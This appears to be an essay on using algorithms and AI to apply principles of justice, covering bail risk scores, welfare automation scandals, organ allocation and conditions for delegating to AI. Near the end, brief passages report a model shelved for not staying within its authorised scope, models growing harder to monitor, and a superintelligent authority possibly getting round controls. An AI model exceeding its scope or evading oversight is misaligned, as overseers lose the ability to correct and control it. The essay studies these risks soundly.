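A society committed to equal basic liberties could interpret that commitment as requiring equal precision, so that a high rating is equally likely to be correct whatever group a person belongs to. It could also interpret it as requiring an equal risk of wrongful detention, so that harmless people are equally unlikely to be jailed, whatever their group. When base rates differ, the formula shows which combinations are possible, but people have to choose among them on other grounds. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

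Equal risk looks closer to Rawls's first principle, because the person with the best claim to be left alone is the one who would do no harm. But nobody faces the average risk of his group. A fifty-year-old with one old conviction will get a low score in either group, and a twenty-year-old with five recent ones will get a high score. To equalise the averages, a judge might have to jail one man and release another with the same forecast because they belong to different groups, and the jailed man could reasonably say that this wasn't equal liberty.

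The base rates are also disputable, because courts record arrests and convictions rather than crimes. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police catch every offender in group A and only half of those in group B. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 20%, and a score trained on them will rate group A as twice as likely to reoffend. Checking that the score is equally precise for both groups would not reveal that policing created this difference, because precision is also measured by arrests.

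Neither kind of equality would be enough. A court that jailed 20% of harmless people in every group would treat the groups alike, but people in them would hardly have adequate liberty. Someone has to decide how likely and how serious a harm must be before a forecast can justify jail. Stone and Mittelstadt make a related complaint that researchers on fair algorithms tacitly accept whoever already holds a power when they debate how to exercise it fairly without asking who is entitled to it.

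### Judges and scores compared

The best-known case for algorithms in bail decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained a program on past cases to predict what defendants would do if released, mainly whether they would miss court. They estimated that if judges had jailed people in order of predicted risk, New York could have cut crime (here mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) add that the simulated gains came with smaller racial disparities.

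The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk defendants accused of minor offenses and jailing lower-risk defendants accused of serious ones. A model trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their lapses.

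These gains are simulated, and nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They may have been more dangerous than released defendants with similar records, because judges can see things the records leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the court's random assignment of cases to judges. If a strict judge jails someone a lenient judge would have released, the behavior of the people the lenient judge did release gives some idea of how the jailed defendant would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

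Later research has looked at judges who could see the scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges in one American city overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The share of released defendants who missed court or reoffended was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the judges had released the same number by following the algorithm.

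The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They said they considered relevant facts it didn't use, such as drug use. The weaker judges were swayed by unrelated cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the defendants who came next.

A defendant's liberty should not depend on how close his hearing is to an election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

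Two randomised trials tested the effect of giving judges the PSA. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge agreed with the score slightly more often after seeing it, but the decisions were no more accurate. The score alone would have been less accurate than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, and following it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A language model also did worse than the judge, though it dated from 2024 or earlier.

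In Dane County, the score's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, but in Utah, where Imai and colleagues ran a trial with 9,855 cases, they were far more lenient. Judges there who didn't see the score released only about 18% of defendants without cash bail, although the PSA recommended this for about 66%. Judges who saw the score released about 24% this way. Whether such a score puts more or fewer people in jail depends on the local judges and on the local formula that turns the ratings into a recommendation, so a government can't know the effect in advance.

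A recommendation can affect a judge's decision separately from the forecast. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks it made leniency less risky for judges, who could presumably point to the recommendation if a defendant reoffended. But judges did not follow lenient recommendations equally for everyone, and Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap in bail decisions between black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

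*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Virginia's sentencing score would have meant longer sentences for young people, and that judges avoided some of this by using their discretion to depart from its recommendations.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because of the scores' limited accuracy. In one review, pretrial scores ranked a defendant who would offend or miss court as riskier than one who wouldn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most scores in use are simple formulas with a few inputs. More advanced programs haven't clearly done better on such data, though they may if they can use the written reports in a defendant's file.

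Unaided judges can also be inconsistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Among cases matched for similarity in the records, a magistrate agreed with his own earlier decisions about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of the cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger, so a young defendant's freedom apparently depended a great deal on which magistrate heard the case. The matched cases may have differed in ways the records didn't show, but missing details can't easily explain a disagreement that regular.

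### Is there a right to a human decision?

If liberty is a limit, perhaps a government may not jail someone on a machine's decision, however accurate it is. The supreme courts of Indiana, in *Malenchik*, and Wisconsin, in *Loomis*, came close to saying so. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how both courts allowed risk scores in sentencing on the ground that judges could still decide how much weight to give them. European data-protection law contains a limited right not to be subject to a machine's decision.

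In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four grounds for such a right: humans might decide more accurately than machines across the whole population; the person affected has an interest in taking part and being given reasons; a machine's decision might not be reasoned or individualized enough to count as a proper act of the state; and machine decisions might harm third parties. Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that also meets standards of due process, privacy and equality.

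The bail studies support him on accuracy. If 90% of judges do worse when they overrule an algorithm, a right based on accuracy would protect defendants who appear before the other 10%. The demand for individual treatment is also weaker than it sounds, because a magistrate who jails nearly every young man with two warrants is applying a crude formula too. Manchanda and colleagues could reproduce most magistrates' decisions with a short series of yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants, although they first set aside the decisions that no such series could explain.

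Participation is a better ground, but many human decisions don't allow it. In the Utah trial, the judges decided from paper files without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. A defendant who could tell a machine that it had confused his record with his cousin's, and have it check, would participate more than those defendants did. He needs a hearing before someone or something that can change the decision when given good reasons.

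The decisions that Manchanda and colleagues set aside, between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases, suggest a more limited role for people. They checked a sample by hand, and each case involved an error on a form, a charge from outside the county, or some detail from the hearing that the database lacked. Most files probably contain some such detail, so finding one doesn't prove it drove the decision. But a wrong entry on a form can put a man in jail, and he needs someone who can notice it. Manchanda and colleagues say people will always be needed for this. This supports a right to have a person review the decision, which a government could respect even if a machine decided first.

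Huq's alternative, a right to an equal machine decision, also leaves open which kind of equality the right requires. When base rates differ between groups, a program can't satisfy every kind. A court enforcing the right would have to choose between equal precision and an equal risk of wrongful detention, a choice that human judges now make without having to admit it.

### Can a state keep a distribution in place?

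Nozick argues that distribution threatens liberty too, although so far it has seemed the safer task for a machine because a government can correct its mistakes and accept partial success. Suppose society has reached whatever pattern of incomes you think just. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket sold for his team's home games. Over the season a million people gladly pay to see him, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. This breaks the pattern, although everyone spent money that was theirs under it. To restore it, the state must either stop people from paying Chamberlain or keep taking the money afterwards. Nozick concludes that no one can maintain a pattern without continually interfering in people's lives.

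When Nozick published this argument in 1974, no government could have interfered continually, even if it had wanted to. Tax officials checked people's incomes about once a year and missed a great deal. A program connected to every bank account could recalculate taxes each night and move part of every ticket price to the poor before Chamberlain left the arena. Each interference would be smaller and cheaper, and the fans might never notice it. Nozick's objection would apply even if interfering cost nothing, because he thinks Chamberlain is entitled to the whole quarter that its owner chose to give him, including the 12 cents the program would take.

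Automation also strengthens the objection because it requires monitoring. To maintain a pattern from day to day, the program needs records of who paid whom. Those records also show which church someone gives to, which newspaper they read and which political meetings they travel to. If the state tracks only bank transfers, people will use cash, so it must either ban cash or track that too, down to the £20 in a birthday card. A Rawlsian can object to this without accepting Nozick's view of property, because surveillance on that scale threatens freedom of conscience and association, which take priority over the difference principle.

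Rawls replies that people misunderstand the difference principle if they think it calls for constant corrections to particular holdings. The principle applies to the background rules of the economy, such as taxes and inheritance law, not to individual transactions. Citizens know these rules in advance and can take them into account when they make contracts. Chamberlain, for example, can find out what tax he will owe before he signs, and he keeps the rest. In Rawls's view, any distribution that comes about under just rules is just, so there is no particular pattern to restore.

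He accepts part of Nozick's point, though. Even if every contract is fair, the results can add up over generations until a few families own most of the wealth and other people's children have much worse prospects. So he wants institutions that keep background conditions just, and he thinks a society must adjust them from time to time. A libertarian can answer that a predictable tax still takes money from people without their consent. The disagreement is then about whether Chamberlain and his fans had full rights to the money before there were any tax laws, and cheaper computing has no bearing on that.

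Rawls's reply limits how a government could use an automated planner. If the planner changed tax rates every night to keep labourers' incomes at exactly 26, nobody could know what a contract was worth when they signed it, and the state would be correcting particular results much as Nozick feared. A program that raises benefits each April in line with prices is acceptable, because anyone can predict what it will do. A harder case is a published formula that sets each person's tax every month according to what everyone else has earned. The rule is public, but Chamberlain couldn't work out in October what he would keep in March.

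## What has happened when governments automated such decisions?

The widow's council is invented, but governments have automated similar decisions for years, and courts and inquiries have examined some of the results. Most of the systems were much simpler than a language model. South Africa's system compares bank deposits with a fixed sum, and the system behind Australia's worst welfare scandal divided a year's income by 26. These cases are weak evidence about how well current AI would judge a claim, but much better evidence about what happens when officials hand over decisions.

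Suppose the council's system refuses the widow care she ought to have. The council may have written a bad rule, such as one that ignores dementia. The rule may be good, but the system may have used wrong data, such as a medical record from before her fall. Or the rule and the data may both be right, but the program may apply the rule incorrectly. Any of these mistakes does more damage if she can't get it corrected on appeal.

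### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa's constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must fulfil progressively within its available resources. In May 2020, the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid R350 a month to unemployed adults with no other income. It now pays R370, about US$23, to adults whose income is below R624 a month.

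Twala (2025), the judge who reviewed the scheme in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, describes how it decides who is poor enough to qualify. People apply online. The social security agency checks their names against government databases on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks their banks how much money came in that month. Under regulations from April 2022, the bank's figure prevailed if it conflicted with the databases.

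The bank check doesn't distinguish income from other deposits. A woman whose sister sends her R700 to buy school shoes for a nephew appears to have an income of R700 and loses the grant. The databases were also out of date. In a 2021 report, a South African research unit and National Treasury staff said the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. They estimated that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. They inferred this from the age of the data and the rate at which people change jobs, rather than counting actual cases, but both sides in the lawsuit accepted that the databases were unreliable.

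According to the judgment, approvals for the grant fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, just after the government made the process online-only and cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports a fall from 16 million beneficiaries at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, and attributes it to the new digital process. But the drop between March and April came from fewer people applying. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and the agency approved about 69% of them in both months. The figures don't show how many people gave up because of the website and how many because of the lower threshold. After a lawsuit led the government to raise the threshold to R624, approvals recovered to 8.3 million by March 2023.

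Rejected applicants could appeal to a tribunal, but they couldn't submit evidence that wasn't in their original application. A man listed as employed in an old tax record couldn't send in his dismissal letter. A tribunal that sees only the information behind the first refusal will tend to refuse again. The state conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow.

In January 2025, Twala struck down both automated checks, the online-only rule, and the ban on new evidence. He held that the threshold and the grant were too low. He also held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, which excludes the money for the nephew's shoes. He saw nothing wrong with asking applicants about gifts, as long as officials didn't count every gift as income. He found that 10% to 15% of the people the agency approved weren't receiving their money each month.

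Twala's most serious finding was that the government was using the checks to keep down the number of recipients. The government accepted that about 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but it had budgeted for only 10.5 million. The Treasury denied this motive and said that the checks prevented fraud and waste.

When the government appealed, the applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, argued that a state that can't afford to pay everyone should change the eligibility criteria openly. Suppose 12 million people are eligible and there is money for 8 million. Parliament could lower the threshold until only the poorest 8 million qualified, and voters could see what it had done. If it leaves the threshold alone and lets outdated databases exclude 4 million people, it saves the same amount, but people lose the grant because their records are wrong, and some of them will be among the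 poorest. This approach also fails Rawls's publicity condition, because the published rule isn't the one that determines who gets paid.

GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* describes the hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. The state's lawyers said that no system is perfect, and that having people process the 15 million names on it would cause "administrative paralysis". One judge asked why people who couldn't afford a phone shouldn't get help at the agency's offices. Brickhill replied that the agency could keep its online system, since the order only gave new applicants another way to apply. Scale is a good reason not to have officials decide every case every month, but a weaker reason for refusing to look at a dismissal letter.

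The state also argued that the judgment was unaffordable. The Treasury told the court that the applicants' demands could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the threshold rose. Its October budget documents, summarised in allAfrica's *South Africa*, gave a lower figure of R74 billion, compared with about R36 billion now. By comparison, the R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government had put its plans for a permanent replacement on hold until the judgment.

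### Australia's aged-care assessments

Under Australia's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, a trained assessor interviews each older person who applies for home care and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Two algorithms then determine the person's priority and which of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, they receive. The assessor can't change the result. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, the assessor still prepares the support plan and approves some services, but only within the limits the algorithms have set.

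Assessors could once override the tool. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that it emerged at a Senate hearing that the government decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, the government did so against expert advice, to make results consistent across thousands of people. Consistency is a respectable aim, but an algorithm that underestimates one kind of need will do so for everyone who has it. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what the government had turned it into.

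Nobody has published evidence that the funding levels match what people need. The best way to find out would be to assess many people, record the care they receive and see how well they do, but the government instead had experts estimate how much support people with each set of answers would need. The tool also combines 11 smaller assessments. If each were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for about 72% of people. Many of those errors wouldn't change anyone's funding, but a person placed one level too low can lose between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

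By April 2026, about 800 people had asked for a review. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Complaints can't establish an error rate, because many people who get too little funding will never realise it. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 6,400 people died waiting, but that figure can't establish an error rate either, because the queue was long for other reasons too. The minister blamed care providers' lack of capacity.

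The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the health department had run the system unreasonably. He mostly criticised how the department had set up and supervised the algorithms, and didn't test whether their decisions were clinically right. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he said the department had not understood important parts of the legal framework it created, and perhaps still didn't. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, and that the trials and consultations it cited concerned earlier versions of the tool. The department published some of the scoring rules on 6 October, less than three weeks before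 the report.

Anderson recommended changing the law so that assessors could override the algorithms, and a Senate committee recommended the same in November. The government has promised an independent review in the first half of 2027. It also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). That route would help some people, but assessors who see a mistake would still be unable to correct it themselves.

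The trade publication iTnews reported in July 2026 that an Australian disability-insurance bill would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations". This raises a related worry, because deciding whether a disabled person's support is reasonable, for instance, means interpreting a rule as well as applying it.

### Robodebt and other welfare scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the clearest case of a wrong rule. It took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight, treat her as having hidden that amount in every fortnight she claimed, and demand money back. The tax records and the arithmetic were correct, but an average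 couldn't show what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight, and the law didn't allow the government to raise debts on that basis. Recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, often with payslips several years old. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

In a smaller Australian case, the law was wrongly applied. The law on cancelling jobseekers' payments had changed, but the software kept cancelling them automatically, without anyone considering the jobseeker's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, and the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* describes the problem as "the law is changed but the system isn't". Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) reports 964 cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. Better legislation couldn't have helped these people, because the software wasn't following the legislation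 already in force.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the government had presented its risk-scoring system as an objective replacement for officials' discretion, but that the system treated dual nationality and low income as signs of dishonesty. The repayment rules made the harm far worse, because the authority could demand a whole year's benefits back over a small paperwork mistake, and the courts allowed this for years. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

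O'Sullivan argues that balancing a fraud-detection system's errors across groups would not make the system acceptable if mass surveillance of the poor is itself wrong. Many people would reply that any benefit system needs some checks, and that it is better to make them fairly.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare office built a model called Smart Check to help decide which new applications to investigate for fraud and errors, and it made fairness an explicit aim of the model. MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project together in 2025.

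Smart Check scored each application using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and whether she had claimed before. The city left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose a model whose workings people could inspect. A high score led only to an investigation, and a caseworker still decided whether the applicant got the money. The city also took outside advice and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project.

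The engineers trained the model on the results of past investigations. When they tested it, it wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, although it had no information about their nationality. To correct this, they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems in 40% of migrants' files and 20% of everyone else's. Engineers could give extra weight to the migrants' clean files and to the other group's problem files until the weighted rate was 30% in both groups. The model would then be less likely to rely on characteristics that happen to be common among migrants. In the city's tests, the reweighting largely worked.

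In 2023, the city tried Smart Check on real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the cases that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

One likely reason is that the model was trained on data about people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. A model that treats groups equally in one population may not do so in another. The pilot was also small, so some of the difference between groups could be due to chance.

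Amsterdam handled the failure well. It said in advance what it would measure, tested the model on real applicants before relying on it, and dropped it when the results were bad. But the recipients' council objected to the city treating people as suspects because they had asked for help. That objection would have stood even if Smart Check had wrongly flagged the same share of every group, and the city would have had to answer it with a political argument.

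### Who gets the next liver?

Organ allocation is different because it unavoidably means refusing some people who need help. When a liver becomes available, a patient who doesn't get it may die. Doctors have therefore had to state their distributive principle explicitly, and people have argued about it in public.

Since 2018, the UK has used a transplant benefit score to decide who is offered most livers from brain-dead donors. The score uses facts about the patient and the donor to predict how much of the next five years the patient would survive with the liver and without it. The patient with the largest difference between the two gets the offer. The most urgent patients are on a separate list. A surgeon can turn down a liver that is unsuitable for her patient, but she can't choose who gets it instead.

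Suppose a woman of 30 would live an average of 3.5 of the next five years without a liver transplant and 4.8 with one, a benefit of 1.3 years. A man of 63 would live 1.5 years without it and 4.3 with it, a benefit of 2.8. He gets the liver because his score is higher. But suppose she would gain 25 years over her whole life and he would gain 12. Most of her benefit would come after the fifth year, and the formula doesn't count those years. Younger patients also tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their scores further.

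Critics, including some transplant doctors, therefore argue that the scheme is unfair to the young, and the Financial Times brought their complaint to a wide audience in 2023. A defender can answer that predictions beyond five years are much less reliable, and that the man will probably die first if he is passed over. A formula that counted every future year might instead be unfair to older patients, because it might almost never give a liver to anyone over 60.

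A utilitarian would want to count all the years, as far as anyone can predict them. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off has to decide whether that means the patient who will die soonest or the one who has had the least life so far. The choice between policies P and Q likewise depended on who counted as least advantaged. Rawls's own principle doesn't apply here, because it isn't meant for sharing goods among known individuals. If the rule is wrong, everyone can see the mistake. Patients and doctors who object to it can point to the number five and say what they would put in its place. South Africans who were excluded by an old database record could not do this.

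### Choosing whom to check in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that selects which Universal Credit claims to review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people on low incomes. The model doesn't stop payments, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's assurance that staff will always decide each claim. The department says its review programme has already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments.

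But being selected for review is itself a burden. Claimants have to find documents and answer intrusive questions, and they may spend weeks worrying about their rent. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which studies how welfare systems treat people, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. So for each review that finds an error, nearly four find none. A better way of selecting claims could help claimants as well as the Treasury. If 40% of reviews found an error, that number would fall to one and a half.

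The average could improve while some groups did worse. The Lab says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad, and it fears that a model trained on past data could do the same. Claimants can't check whether it does, because the department keeps some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters can't evade them. A disabled woman facing her third review in two years may suspect that her disability is the reason, but even if an official decides each review correctly, that won't remedy her being selected so often. The department says it will consider alternatives if the trial goes badly.

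### Sorting the failures

| Case | Main failures | Who could correct the system | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African grant | Wrong rule, wrong data, no effective appeal | A tribunal that couldn't hear new evidence | High Court struck down the rules in 2025; appeal undecided in late November 2026 |
| Australian aged care | Rule of unproven accuracy, no override | The department, on review, but not the assessor | Ombudsman and senators called for an override |
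| Robodebt | Wrong rule | Officials, if the recipient disproved the debt | Royal commission condemned it |
| Australian jobseekers | Wrong application | Nobody, before the payment stopped | Ombudsman criticised it |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Wrong rule, biased risk scores | Officials and courts, which were slow to act | Government resigned |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Unequal errors in the pilot | Caseworkers | City abandoned it |
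| UK liver offers | Disputed rule | Surgeons could only decline an offer | Public argument about age |
| UK benefit reviews | None established yet | Staff decide each claim, but not the selection | Trial continuing |

The categories overlap. South Africa's bank check looks like a case of wrong data because it counts gifts as income. But the government defended counting them, so the data were right under its definition of income. Judge Twala ruled that this definition was wrong. A program can't be tested for accuracy until someone has settled what it is supposed to measure.

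More capable AI would have helped with some of these failures. A language model processing a R700 deposit labelled "school shoes" could have sent the woman a question about it, and it might have detected that a student's earnings stopped in June. It could not have detected that a man had lost his job if its only record was two years old and he wasn't allowed to send another. And if the government had set it to count every deposit as income, a more capable model would have found deposits that the existing system missed, and refused more people.

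These cases can't show how often automation fails, because courts and ombudsmen investigate systems that people complain about, rather than those that, for example, raise every pension by the right amount. Officials also make mistakes when they decide cases without software, and these are harder to count because they are scattered across thousands of files. Robodebt's faulty rule, by contrast, produced the same error in hundreds of thousands of letters, which did enormous harm but also left plenty of evidence.

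## What may be delegated, and on what conditions?

Amsterdam's fraud model could only send an application to an investigator, while Australia's aged-care tool sets a person's funding, which the assessor can't change. Both sorted people who had asked for help, but Amsterdam could stop its model's mistakes more easily because it had given the model less to decide. A society that wants AI to apply its principles must decide how much to delegate, as well as whether to delegate.

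### Four degrees of delegation

The widow's council could use its home-care system in four ways. It could treat the system's estimate as *advice*, which an official reads alongside the nurse's notes before deciding for herself. It could treat the estimate as a *default*, which takes effect unless an official changes it. It could let the system make *binding decisions with appeal*, so that an official sees the file only if the claimant complains. Or it could make the system's decisions *final*, so that nobody can change them.

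Letting a machine make a final decision is sometimes less worrying than letting it advise. If two families have equal claims to one flat, a machine can choose between them by drawing lots, as long as anyone can check the draw. But advice can be more powerful than it sounds. An official who must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If she approves nearly everything the machine recommends, its recommendations are in effect the council's default decisions, even if the rulebook calls them advice.

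Giving a system decisions also differs from trusting it. A council trusts a system to the extent that the system could do serious harm before anyone stopped it. Software that stores every tenant's file makes no housing decisions, but if it could alter the files unnoticed, the council is trusting it a great deal. A published formula that ranks applicants by years on the waiting list decides who gets a flat but requires little trust, because applicants can redo the calculation. Before trusting a system, a council needs evidence that it will follow its instructions and report honestly on what it did. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Before giving a system decisions, the council also needs evidence that it will weigh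 people's claims as the public rule requires, because a system that is honest and follows instructions could still misjudge who deserves a flat.

### What the law asks of human delegates

The US Congress has long left many technical questions to agencies whose staff are more expert than legislators or judges, though these agencies may drift from their purpose or come to serve the industries they regulate. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the law that controls these agencies offers lessons for delegating to AI. His examples concern AI governance, such as letting a system propose the level of risk at which a company must test a new model more thoroughly. But agencies also hand out benefits, so the lessons carry over to applying principles of justice.

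Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. American courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest, so a council should set itself a higher standard. To delegate a question of major significance, Congress must say so very clearly. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may need to stay with people or under their close direction. In a Rawlsian society, the political liberties would be first among these matters.

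An agency must also give the reasons on which it actually acted, and may not substitute better ones its lawyers think of later. It must consider the whole record of evidence. Before it makes a rule, it has to publish a draft and let people comment, partly because those affected often know things the agency doesn't. Courts then review what it did. American courts stopped deferring in 2024 to an agency's reading of the statute that gives it power. An equivalent rule for AI would let a system apply the phrase "unable to live alone safely" but leave a court to say what the phrase covers.

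Finally, a legislature can repeal the statute that created an agency. Rost would require periodic reauthorisation for the AI authority he imagines, so that its power would lapse unless it was renewed. Reauthorisation is a better safeguard than a right to repeal, because a legislature that has grown dependent on a system may put off repeal indefinitely.

AI might meet some of these demands more easily than officials do. If one of several thousand officials has an odd prejudice, a successful appeal corrects one decision but probably doesn't change the official's habits. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that giving such decisions to one or a few specialised systems would allow more rigorous testing and correction. That is true only if somebody uses the appeals to correct the system as well as the single decision. The duty to give true reasons is harder for AI to meet. Caputo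 hopes that interpretability research and monitoring models' written reasoning could give a fuller guarantee than human agencies offer, but OpenAI's results on Astra show that models can become harder to monitor as they improve.

### Must overseers understand what they oversee?

Rost sets six necessary conditions for giving an artificial system a role in government. He then applies them to a superintelligent authority with a limited remit, assuming that it at least tries to do its job.

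| Condition | What it asks | Why the superintelligent authority has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens accept the grounds of its authority? | They can't follow its reasons |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, question it and penalise it? | They can't judge its answers |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It may be able to get round the controls |
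| Non-domination | Can citizens contest and control what it does? | Its greater ability gives it power they can't check |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | It does almost everything better, so its remit grows |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Too much depends on one system |

He thinks that better institutions might solve the problems with subsidiarity and resilience, and that technical progress might solve those with accountability and corrigibility. The problems with legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. In his view, existing theories of government all assume that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly comparable power, and nobody has had to state this assumption because it has always been true.

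Secrecy is a different problem from incomprehensibility. When judges in Wisconsin used COMPAS scores, they couldn't see how the program worked because its maker claimed a trade secret. A court order or a better contract could fix that, but being able to inspect every step wouldn't help if no human could follow them.

A critic could say that Rost has rigged the test, since a system defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail conditions that require people to understand it. Rost replies that the conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't designed to fail everything. This answers part of the objection, but his conclusion about superintelligence still follows largely from its definition. It also leaves open how far a system's abilities can exceed people's before they can no longer oversee it.

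The example of central banks suggests that the gap can be fairly wide. Legislators can hold a bank to its inflation target because the target is a number, people outside the bank can measure inflation, and other economists can dispute the bank's explanations. If the bank chose its own target and produced the only inflation figures, legislators would have to take its word.

Courts review agencies' decisions with even less expertise. In 1983, in a case that Caputo cites, the US Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency had doubts about the seat belts but hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The judges could see that gap without knowing how to design an airbag, but they needed somebody to point it out, and the car insurers who brought the case knew a good deal about crashes.

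So overseers needn't be the equals of those they oversee, and if Rost means that they must be, the claim is too strong. But someone independent of the delegate must be able to measure its results or find errors in its argument. A nurse can check a home-care decision in this way. Perhaps nobody could check a superintelligent planner's claim that one tax schedule will do the most for the least advantaged over thirty years. A rival AI would help only if it didn't share the planner's mistakes.

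Overseers also need power to act on an objection. If enough national parliaments in the European Union object that a draft law deals with something better left to them, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it. Rost recounts that twelve parliaments objected in 2012 to a draft law on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew the draft without conceding the objection, and said it did so because member governments didn't support the law.

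### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Many governments hope to meet these conditions by having a person review the machine's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people files on defendants awaiting trial, some with a risk score and some without. The score didn't make the participants' decisions more accurate, and in some experimental conditions it widened the racial disparity.

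Reviewers can also miss errors they ought to notice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. In one of the bail studies, most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore only lead them to overrule correct recommendations instead of accepting wrong ones.

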